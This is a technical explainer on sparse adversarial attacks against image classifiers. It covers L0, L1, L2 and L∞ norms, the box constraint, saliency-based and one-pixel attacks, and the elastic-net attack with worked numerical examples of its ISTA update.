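# Sparse adversarial attacks with L1 regularisation, and what they show about feature importance in image classifiers

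## Adversarial images, and two ways to keep a change small

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Most attacks change nearly every pixel value by a tiny amount. Sparse attacks change only a few values, often by a lot. Researchers commonly find these changes by limiting or penalising their L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. They build sparse attacks partly to test how easily a classifier fails, and partly to infer from the locations of the changes which parts of an image its decisions depend on.

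### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as an array of numbers, called entries. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as hw entries between 0 and 1, and a colour image as 3hw entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 entries. Those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072. ImageNet photographs, which come in 1,000 classes, have 150,528 entries each at the usual working size of 224 by 224 pixels.

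The classifier is a function that maps this array to one score per class. These scores are called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest number.

The gradient of a class score with respect to the image lists, for each entry, the rate at which the score changes when that entry rises slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. Multiplying each rate by the change in its entry and adding up the products gives an estimate of how much the score will change. The estimate is good for small changes to the entries but can be badly off for large ones, such as those sparse attacks make.

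### Adversarial examples

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. The changes were so slight that a person can hardly see them, but AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their figure "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left about half the answers correct, even though it makes the digits hardly readable.

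In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of these networks and used that idea to derive a quick attack. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and shifts every entry by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Later attacks repeat this step many times with smaller shifts. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, makes the classifier harder to fool, though mostly by the kind of perturbation used in training.

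An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner point out that you can make an untargeted attack by running a targeted one for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and all its parameters, so can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Black-box attacks are the realistic threat to a system behind a company's interface, but someone studying how a particular network works normally has full access to it, and most attacks that bear on feature importance are white-box.

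### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers measure its size with four norms, and which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm used. For example, a colour image with three pixels has nine entries (a red, green and blue value for each pixel). Perturbation A adds 0.3 to the first pixel's red value, subtracts 0.4 from its blue value and changes nothing else. Perturbation B adds 0.1 to all nine entries.

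| Norm | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 9 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| L2 | Euclidean length (root of the sum of squares) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A is the smaller change by L0 and L1, and B is the smaller by L2 and L∞. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.1 may use B but not A, and one with an L1 limit of 0.8 may use A but not B. L0 ignores the size of each change (doubling A would leave its L0 size at 2), so it is not strictly a norm, though it is usually called one. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes rather than counting changed entries, yet minimising it tends to leave most entries unchanged. Following earlier work, Carlini and Wagner treat norms of this kind as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though they note that no distance metric measures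 this perfectly.

Perturbation A changes two entries but only one pixel, and some papers count entries while others count pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, and see little meaning in a measure that lets an attacker alter one colour without the others. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that many sparse attacks nonetheless penalise each entry separately. An attack that alters one colour value in each of 100 pixels changes 0.07% of the entries of an ImageNet picture but 0.2% of its pixels, so two papers can report sparsities that differ by a factor of three for the same perturbation.

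Every attack must also respect the box constraint, which keeps each altered entry between 0 and 1, because an image file cannot hold a red value of 1.7. This limit rarely affects dense attacks but constantly affects sparse ones, which must make large changes to the few entries they alter. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) tried an L1 attack without the constraint on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. It fooled the network on almost 100% of images while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered values back into the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

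### Dense and sparse attacks on one picture

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, show the contrast on a picture of a panda. An iterated gradient-sign attack, which is dense, changed 150,523 of the picture's 150,528 entries. Their own sparse attack, which starts from a dense perturbation and discards nearly all of it, changed 4. They computed both perturbations on VGG-16 and tested the altered pictures on a related network, VGG-19. It labelled both "mink", with 98.6% confidence for the dense version and 97.9% for the sparse one.

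Lin and colleagues describe these numbers as counts of pixels, but their percentages are correct only if the numbers count entries, of which the image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The four changes therefore affect two to four pixels. This is also a single picture, which they chose as an illustration. A rival sparse attack changed 425 entries of the same panda image, and VGG-19 still classified it as a panda.

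### The smallest change, or the most damage within a budget

"Keep the change small" can mean two different things, and Modas (2022), in the thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, sets them side by side. One form looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from the label of x, and x + δ stays in the box.

The other fixes a budget ε in advance and looks for the greatest damage within it:

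maximise loss(x + δ, y) such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ stays in the box.

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change δ in whichever norm the attacker has picked. For a targeted attack, the first form requires the classifier to predict the attacker's chosen label, and the second maximises that label's score.

The first form gives each image's distance from the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier's answer changes. The second gives a yes or no for each image, and an attack success rate at that budget over a whole test set. SparseFool takes the first form, measuring size with the L1 norm, and the fast gradient sign method takes the second. Current tests of robustness to pixel-sparse attacks also use a budget. In the version that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) adopts, the attacker may change at most k pixels,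 each to any valid value. The standard test in that setting, sparse-AutoAttack, runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. An attack designed to minimise the perturbation may look weak in such a test because it was designed for a different goal.

In practice the condition "the label must change" is awkward to optimise, since a label either flips or does not. Szegedy and colleagues got round this with a penalty. They minimised

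c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target label)

inside the box, where the loss is small when the classifier gives the target label, and searched over the constant c for a value that gave a close adversarial example. A large c favours small perturbations and a small c favours success. They used the L2 norm. With the L1 norm in its place, the same expression becomes the L1-regularised attack.

Neither form guarantees finding the smallest perturbation. The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of the image, so a search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Under L0 the problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Finding a perturbation of a certain size therefore shows only that the smallest one is no larger. Three entries, or a different four, might have worked in place of the four that Lin and colleagues found, and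 Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that the smallest perturbation need not be unique.

### Importance maps and the first sparse attacks

Sparse attacks grew out of attempts to find which parts of an image classifiers use. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed the gradient saliency map. They took the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the image and kept the largest absolute value across each pixel's three colour channels. Bright pixels in the map are those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to coincide with the object.

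A class activation map uses values from inside the network. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used networks whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, often 14 by 14, each recording where in the image some visual pattern appears. Such a network computes the logit for a class by averaging each grid, multiplying the average by a weight for that class and adding up the results. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the grids themselves by these weights and added them together, which gives one grid showing how much each location contributes to the class. They then stretched this grid to the size of the image. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out a dog's head but not a single pixel.

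Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. Their white-box attack on MNIST digits scores each pixel by multiplying how much brightening it would raise the target class's output by how much it would lower the combined output of the other classes. A pixel that wouldn't do both scores zero. Few pixels do both on their own, so the attack scores them in pairs, sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the gradients and repeats. It made the classifier choose the target digit 97.1% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the 784 pixels, or about 32.

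*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel, to any colour, and uses no gradients. Each candidate change is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 400 candidates, breeds 400 more in each round and keeps the better of each parent and child, judging only by the classifier's output probabilities. On three networks, the attack fooled between 63.5% and 72.9% of images from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which includes blurred and rotated pictures and some that already contain random bad pixels. On the original test set, under tighter conditions for the attacker, the range was 22.6% to 35.2%. On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on 16% of images, with an average confidence of only 23% in the winning wrong label.

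Results like these look like evidence about which pixels matter because an attack is closer to an experiment than a saliency map or an activation map, which is calculated from an unaltered image. If changing only three pixels flips the classifier's answer, those changes caused the flip. A dense perturbation is also an experiment, but it changes pixels all over the image, so it doesn't isolate the ones that matter. Modas accordingly expects sparse perturbations to help identify "salient image features", and Heshmati and colleagues recommend sparsity for finding the "fragile" items in an input.

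The fragile pixels in an image may not be the salient ones. A pixel is fragile if changing it can change the classifier's answer, and salient, in the sense most readers would give the word, if it helped to produce the original answer. When Su and colleagues' attack changes the label by putting a bright dot on a photograph, the original colour at that spot may have been supporting the old label, or the dot may have added evidence for the new label that wasn't in the photograph before.

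## Why an L1 limit concentrates the change on few features

A linear score shows why minimising the L1 norm tends to leave most entries unchanged, because you can solve that case exactly.

### The smallest change to a linear score

Suppose the score is w·x, the sum of the image's entries, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A perturbation δ then changes the score by exactly w·δ, whatever the image. With several classes, the score can be the current class's logit minus one rival's, and the label flips once this difference falls below zero. The attacker wants the smallest δ that lowers the score by a margin m, so that w·δ = −m. We ignore the box constraint for now.

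Each entry should move down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative, because this lowers the score. How far it should move depends on the norm.

The L∞ norm measures only the largest single change, so once one entry has moved by t, moving all the others by t doesn't increase the norm. Together these changes lower the score by t‖w‖₁. To lower it by m, the attacker therefore moves every entry by t = m/‖w‖₁.

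A unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 norm whichever entry it is made on, but it lowers the score most on the entry with the largest absolute weight. The attacker therefore puts the whole change on that entry, and the perturbation has L1 size m/‖w‖∞. If two entries tie for the largest absolute weight, the attacker can split the change between them in any way.

Under L2, the penalty grows with the square of each change, so the first small change to an entry adds very little and each further one adds more. The optimal solution therefore spreads the change across entries in proportion to their weights, with δ = −mw/‖w‖₂² and L2 norm m/‖w‖₂. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe this solution geometrically as the perpendicular from the image to the decision boundary.

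With weights (4, 3, 1) and a margin of 1, the L∞ solution changes all three entries by 0.125. The L2 solution changes them by 0.154, 0.115 and 0.038, and the L1 solution changes only the first entry, by 0.25.

### Dual norms and the corners of the L1 ball

Each of these sizes is m divided by a norm of the weights. For a perturbation measured in L1 that norm is L∞, for one measured in L∞ it is L1, and L2 goes with itself. Mathematicians call the two norms in such a pair dual. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has size 1. For L1 the proof takes one line:

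|w·δ| ≤ Σ|wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ‖w‖∞ ‖δ‖₁.

A perturbation must therefore have an L1 norm of at least m/‖w‖∞ to lower the score by m. This bound is a special case of Hölder's inequality, which pairs the Lp and Lq norms whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When there are several rival classes, the attacker computes the distance to each and targets the nearest, which can depend on the norm. Suppose two rivals both trail by a margin of 1, one with weights (4, 0, 0) and the other with weights (3, 3, 3). The first is nearer in L1, at a distance of 1/4 against 1/3, while the second is nearer in L∞, at 1/9 against 1/4. An L1 attack and an L∞ attack on the same photograph can therefore produce different wrong labels.

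In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of w and changes with the image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extend the linear formula to a guarantee for such classifiers. They divide the margin by the largest dual norm of the lead's gradient within some distance R of the image. No perturbation smaller than both this result and R can flip the label. For L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries.

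The L1 solution is usually drawn for an image with two entries, with the change to one on the horizontal axis and the change to the other on the vertical axis. All perturbations that lower the score by m lie on a straight line, and the smallest is where a shape growing outwards from the origin first touches that line. The perturbations of a given L1 size form a diamond with its corners on the axes. Unless the line is parallel to one of its sides, the diamond first touches it at a corner, where only one entry has changed. For L2 the shape is a circle, which touches the line at a point where both entries have usually changed. For L∞ it is a square, which touches the line at one of its corners, where both have changed equally. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, the L1 shape has 6,144 corners, one for raising and one for lowering each entry.

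### Adding the box constraint

Each entry must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose the image has the three values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the weights are again (4, 3, 1). All the weights are positive, so the attacker lowers the score by darkening, and each entry can fall by at most its own value. (An entry with value x and a negative weight would be raised instead, by at most 1 − x.) The score must again fall by 1. Under L1 the attacker would like to lower the first entry by 0.25, but that entry can fall by only 0.1.

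| Norm minimised | Reduction in each entry | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.10, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.40 | 3 |
| L2 | (0.10, 0.18, 0.06) | 0.18 | 0.214 | 0.34 | 3 |
| L1 | (0.10, 0.20, 0) | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.30 | 2 |
| L0 | (0, 0.333, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the first entry changes by as much as its limit allows, which lowers the score by 0.4 and leaves 0.6 to come from the other two entries. Under L∞, both change by 0.15, since 3 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.6. Under L2, they change in proportion to their weights, 3 to 1. Under L1, the whole 0.6 comes from the second entry, which changes by 0.6/3 = 0.2.

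Hein and Andriushchenko derive a general rule for the L1 solution. It changes the entries with the largest weights first, pushing each to its limit, and stops partway through the entry at which the score has fallen far enough. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) proves the matching result for a fixed L1 budget. The best step starts with the entries that have the steepest gradients and changes each as far as it can until the budget runs out. On CIFAR-10 a common budget is 12, and no entry can change by more than 1, so using the whole budget means changing at least 12 entries. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry has room to change by 0.5 on average, so the budget covers about 24 entries. The exact expectation that Croce and Hein compute is slightly higher, but still under 1% of the 3,072 entries.

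The last row of the table shows that minimising L1 does not always change the fewest entries. Under L0, the choice of entries depends on the most each can contribute, which is its weight times its room: 0.4 for the first entry, 1.5 for the second and 1.0 for the third. The second is enough on its own, and so is the third if it goes all the way from 1.0 to 0, so the sparsest solution is not unique even in this small case. Minimising L1 changes the first two entries instead, because their combined change of 0.10 + 0.20 is less than the 0.333 needed from the second alone.

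In the example, the original score is 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.9. The L1 solution changes the first entry first because the score is most sensitive to it, even though that entry contributed the least, so these two measures of feature importance disagree. In a purely black-and-white image, every entry has room of either 0 or 1, so ranking by weight gives the same order as ranking by weight times room among the entries that can move. The two rankings can differ when entries have intermediate values, as most do in a photograph.

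### Why counting entries is a combinatorial problem

The L0 problem is easy to solve for a linear score. Each entry is ranked by the size of its weight times how far it can move in the direction that lowers the score, and entries are changed in that order until the score has fallen far enough. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1, in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. The ranking works because each entry's effect on the score does not depend on changes to the others.

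In a network, the effect of changing one entry can depend on the others. For example, a unit might output x₁ + x₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise, with both inputs starting at 0. Raising either input to 1 alone leaves the output at 0, but raising both gives 1. The gradient at the starting point is zero for both inputs, so neither the gradient nor a test of one entry at a time shows that the pair matters. To be sure of finding such combinations, an attacker would have to try them all and find the right values for each. An ImageNet picture with 150,528 entries has about 11 billion pairs and 570 trillion triples.

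Barceló and colleagues prove that no fast method can find the sparsest perturbation for every network, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k binary inputs can alter the output of a network built from units like the one above. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes in a graph so that every edge has at least one chosen end. You can build a network with one input per node that outputs 1 if every edge has at least one end switched on, and 0 otherwise. If all inputs start off, the smallest set of inputs you can switch on to change the output is a smallest vertex cover. A fast method for finding the sparsest perturbation of any network would therefore also solve vertex cover, for which nobody knows a fast method. The result concerns the worst case, and a particular trained network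 may be easier.

Practical methods rely on approximate rankings. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) directly measure how much each pixel can change the classifier's output, which is the counterpart of weight times room. They set each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 trial images for a CIFAR-10 picture, and then combine the pixels that changed the output most.

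### L1 as a convex surrogate

L0 is also awkward because it gives a search no direction to follow. Reducing a change from 0.3 to 0.01 doesn't affect the count, which drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. L1, by contrast, falls steadily as the change shrinks. It is also convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum of the norm itself.

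L1 is the closest convex function to L0 from below over the range of changes an image allows. L0 counts the changed entries, so each entry adds 0 if it is unchanged and 1 otherwise. Image entries cannot change by more than 1, and between −1 and 1 the absolute value is the highest convex function that never exceeds this count. Summing the absolute values over all entries gives the L1 norm, and *Best Convex Lower Approximations of the l0 Pseudonorm on Unit Balls* (2021) derives the same result as part of a general theory. The L1 size of a valid perturbation therefore never exceeds the number of entries it changes.

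The bound is tighter for an entry with room of only 0.1. Its count is still 1 after any change, so the best convex function below the count rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, ten times as steeply as for an entry with room of 1. If you divide each change by the entry's room before adding them, the solution with the smallest total in the worked example becomes (0, 0.333, 0), which is the L0 solution. Plain L1 doesn't find this solution because it treats every entry as though its room were 1.

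Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a sparse signal from a few linear measurements, has much stronger results about L1. The matrix A and the measurements b = Az are known, the signal z is not, and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) credits Chen, Donoho and Saunders with the idea of looking for the solution with the smallest L1 norm instead of the one with the fewest non-zero entries. Under certain conditions on A, the two solutions are the same. One condition, quoted in *On NP-Hardness of L1/L2 Minimization and Bound Theory of Nonzero Entries* (2024), is that the signal has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries, where μ is the greatest similarity between any two columns of A. If μ is 0.1, the L1 method recovers any signal with up to five non-zero entries. Another condition, the restricted isometry property, requires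 A to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector.

These guarantees do not carry over to attacks on a neural network. They concern a fixed matrix, whereas a network's gradient changes as the perturbation grows, and sparse attacks make large changes. They also help little if you replace the network with its linear approximation at one image. The condition for changing the label to a given rival is then a single equation, w·δ = −m, so A has only one row. Each column is a single number, and any two non-zero columns count as perfectly similar, so μ is 1. The bound then covers only signals with fewer than one non-zero entry, so it applies to no non-zero signal. The standard problem also has no box constraint, and in the worked example the box alone made the L1 and L0 solutions differ.

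The L1 norm is convex, but the set of perturbations that fool a network generally is not, so finding the smallest one is still hard. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes this problem as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, in L1 as in the other Lp norms. L1 attacks are practical because they solve a series of easy linear approximations, though the result may not be the smallest perturbation.

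### Penalties and budgets

With a penalty in place of a limit, λ is the price of each unit of change. For the linear score, the attacker minimises

w·δ + λ‖δ‖₁

inside the box. Moving an entry by a small amount t lowers the score by |wᵢ|t and costs λt. The attacker therefore pushes an entry to its limit if its weight exceeds λ and leaves it alone if its weight is smaller.

In the worked example, no entry changes when λ is above 4. When λ is between 3 and 4, only the first entry changes, and the score falls by 0.4. When λ is between 1 and 3, the second entry also goes to its limit, and the score falls by 1.9. A fall of exactly 1 requires λ to be exactly 3, but at that value every change to the second entry from 0 to 0.5 gives the same total of score plus penalty. An L1 budget of 0.3 gives just one of these tied solutions, (0.10, 0.20, 0). The λ value of 3 is also the rate at which the score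 would fall further if the budget were slightly larger. The elastic-net attack in *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) uses the penalty form with an added squared L2 term, which would break such ties.

For a network, only one direction of this correspondence is certain to hold. If δ minimises loss + λ‖δ‖₁, no perturbation of equal or smaller L1 size can have a lower loss, because its total would then be lower too. So δ is also the best perturbation for a budget equal to its own L1 size. The reverse can fail when the loss is not convex, because the best perturbation for some budgets may not minimise the penalised total for any λ. An attacker also cannot tell in advance how large a perturbation a given λ will produce, and the size varies from image to image. Attacks with a budget avoid this by adjusting a threshold at each step. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks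 Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, reduce every proposed change by the same amount (soft thresholding), clip the result to the box, and search for the amount that brings the L1 size down to the budget.

Their experiments also show that L1 attacks can succeed almost as often when the change is less concentrated. They kept the L1 budget but capped the change to any single entry, and ran three L1 attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained classifier. In each of the 18 cases, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the original success rate. For one attack on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. At that cap, an attack must change at least 1,275 entries to use the full budget of 20. A possible explanation comes from the linear analysis, where spreading the change over many entries reduces its effect only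 slightly if their weights are nearly as large as the largest. The few entries that an L1 attack changes most may then be only slightly more effective than hundreds of others. However, the cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than capping during the search, because the change removed by clipping was not moved to other entries.

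## The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues added the L1 penalty to the strongest L2 attack of the time. They released the work in September 2017 and published it at AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2018. Their results come from networks of that period, trained without any serious defence.

### The objective

Given an original image x₀ and a target class t, the attack minimises

c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

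over all images x whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The first term rewards fooling the classifier, and the other two penalise the size of the perturbation.

Chen and colleagues take the loss f from Carlini and Wagner:

f(x, t) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ).

Suppose first that κ is 0. While another class scores higher than t, f is the gap between t and the highest-scoring class, so lowering f narrows that gap. Once t scores highest, f stays at 0 and its gradient vanishes, leaving only the two distance terms, which pull the image back towards the original. An ordinary training loss would keep falling as the probability of t rose, so an attack that used it would still move the image further from the original to gain confidence after the label had flipped.

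The confidence parameter κ sets how far the logit of t must exceed the next-highest logit before f stops decreasing. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of 5 makes t about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Attackers raise κ when they want the altered image to fool a second network as well. For an untargeted attack, f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, with the same floor at −κ. Chen and colleagues concentrate on targeted attacks because they are harder.

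The constant c weights f relative to distance, so a larger c favours success. Szegedy and colleagues put their c on the norm instead, where it has the opposite effect. The constant β weights the L1 term. With β = 0, the objective is exactly that of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

The name comes from regression, where an elastic net is a penalty that mixes L1 with squared L2. A pure L1 penalty tends to pick one variable from a group of closely correlated ones and drop the rest, while the squared term keeps the group together. In an attack on a linear score with no box constraint, you can solve for each entry separately. An entry doesn't change if c|wᵢ| is at most β, and otherwise changes by (c|wᵢ| − β)/2. With the weights (4, 3, 1) and the margin of 1 from the earlier example, β set to twice c, and c just large enough to close the margin, the three entries change by 0.182, 0.091 and 0. The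 pure L2 solution changed all three, and the pure L1 solution changed only the first.

### One iteration, with numbers

The L1 term has a sharp corner at zero change, where it has no gradient. This corner is what makes exact zeros possible, but ordinary gradient descent handles it badly. Chen and colleagues therefore use the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, which applies gradient descent to the smooth part of the objective and deals with the L1 term in a separate step. Write g for the smooth part, c·f plus the squared L2 distance. Each iteration starts from a working image y, initially the original, and does four things:

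1. It takes a gradient step of size α, which gives z = y − α∇g(y).
2. It applies soft thresholding. Any entry of z within β of its original value goes back to that value, and every other entry moves β closer to it.
3. It clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the new image x.
4. It adds momentum, setting the next working image to x plus a fraction k/(k + 3) of the difference between x and the previous x, where k counts the iterations from 0.

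For the earlier image with values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the current class leads the target by 1, and the gradient of that lead is (4, 3, 1). Let c = 5, α = 0.01 and β = 0.06. This β is large so that a single step shows every case. The squared distance has zero gradient at the original image, so the gradient of g is 5 × (4, 3, 1) = (20, 15, 5). The gradient step therefore lowers the entries by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

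| Entry | Original | After gradient step | After soft thresholding | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Third | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lead has dropped from 1 to 0.33. The momentum fraction is zero in the first iteration, so the second iteration starts from (0, 0.41, 1.00). The second iteration lowers the second entry to 0.322 and again returns the third to 1.00. Under these settings, the third entry will end every iteration at 1.00, because each gradient step moves it by 0.05 and soft thresholding then undoes the move. After the second iteration, momentum lowers the second entry slightly further, to 0.300, before the next gradient step.

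### Searching over c and choosing an image

The right c for a given image isn't known in advance, so the attack tries several values, using a search procedure from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini's (2016) code for that attack, *l2_attack.py*, starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For example, if 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds, the next value is 0.55.

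Chen and colleagues run nine such rounds of 1,000 iterations each, or 9,000 gradients for every image and target. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) criticises the same search in the Carlini-Wagner attack as requiring too much computation for adversarial training. Croce and Hein later reported that their attack with a fixed L1 budget outperforms its competitors, especially when computation is limited. In the notes to their code, Chen and colleagues suggest fixing c at a large value and running a single round. This avoids most of the computation but gives up the search for the c that produces the smallest perturbation.

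A run usually finds many images that fool the classifier. Under the elastic-net rule, the attack returns the one whose perturbation δ has the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and under the L1 rule, the one with the smallest ‖δ‖₁. On ImageNet with β = 0.001, the average L1 norm is 69.5 under the elastic-net rule and 40.9 under the L1 rule. With an L1 norm of 69.5, the L1 term in the elastic-net total is only about 0.07, compared with roughly 2.4 for the squared L2 term, so the elastic-net rule in effect selects by L2 norm.

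### A threshold that ignores the step size

In the textbook form of ISTA, the threshold is αβ. Each iteration replaces g with its linear approximation at the current image and adds a term that keeps the step short. After multiplying through by α, the problem is to minimise

½‖x − z‖₂² + αβ‖x − x₀‖₁

over the box, where z is the image after the gradient step. For a single entry, the solution lies αβ closer to the original value than z does, or exactly at the original value if z is already within αβ of it. The formula that Chen and colleagues publish uses β instead, and the proof in their supplement leaves the step size out.

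The textbook algorithm would subtract β if the L1 term had weight β/α, so with α = 0.01 the effective penalty is 100 times the stated one. In the worked example, the textbook threshold would have been 0.0006, and the third entry would have fallen to 0.9506 instead of returning to 1. The gradient needed to move an entry from its original value is anything above 6 under the published rule, compared with 0.06 under the textbook rule.

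Two widely available reimplementations, in the AdverTorch (*ead.py*; Araujo, 2019) and Torchattacks libraries, follow the published formula and subtract β whatever the step size. Both shrink the step size towards zero in proportion to the square root of the fraction of iterations remaining, so the effective L1 weight, β divided by the step size, keeps rising. With β = 0.001 and an initial step of 0.01, it starts at 0.1, reaches 0.14 halfway through and is 1 when 1% of the iterations remain.

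The attack still works, because it keeps the best successful image from anywhere in the run, and a rising penalty has the effect of trying a range of penalties. But β is not the penalty weight that it is in the objective, so halving the step size without changing β doubles the penalty. The larger threshold probably also accounts for much of the concentration in the published results. At β = 0.001, the textbook rule would pull an entry back by at most 0.00001 per iteration, or 0.01 over a full run of 1,000 iterations.

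### Why the tanh substitution gives large L1 perturbations

Carlini and Wagner instead enforce the box constraint by writing each entry as x = (1 + tanh w)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every real number w, and optimising w freely with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. Chen and colleagues tried the same substitution with the L1 term included. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified MNIST test digits, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target for each (their "average case"). Both methods succeeded every time, and the table gives the average size of the perturbations.

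| β | L1, tanh | L2, tanh | L∞, tanh | L1, soft thresholding | L2, soft thresholding | L∞, soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.0001 | 23.11 | 2.013 | 0.517 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 |
| 0.001 | 22.42 | 1.977 | 0.512 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 22.27 | 2.026 | 0.530 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cuts the L1 size by 40% with soft thresholding but hardly changes it with tanh. As the L1 size falls, the largest single change grows from about half of the brightness range to 85.2% of it, as expected when the same effect has to come from fewer changes or more unequal ones.

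Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of the tanh version to the corner in the L1 term. The slope of |x − x₀| is 1 or −1 no matter how small the change, so gradient descent does not slow down as an entry approaches its original value. Instead, it steps back and forth across that value and almost never lands on it. Soft thresholding lands on it exactly, but the tanh version can't use soft thresholding because the L1 penalty, written in terms of w, contains the tanh and no longer has the simple solution above. Replacing Adam with three other gradient methods gave similar results.

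The threshold suggests a second cause, which may matter more. At the same β, the tanh version minimises the objective with an L1 weight of β, while the soft-thresholding version in effect uses a weight at least 100 times larger. The table's averages are consistent with this. They include only successful attacks with κ = 0, so f is zero and the objective is β times the L1 size plus the squared L2 size. At β = 0.01, the averages give about 4.3 for tanh and 5.9 for soft thresholding, so the tanh images are better solutions to the stated objective. (Squaring an average is not the same as averaging squares, but the gap is wide.) The soft-thresholding images have a lower objective only if the L1 weight exceeds about 0.19, and the effective weight, β/α, starts at 1.

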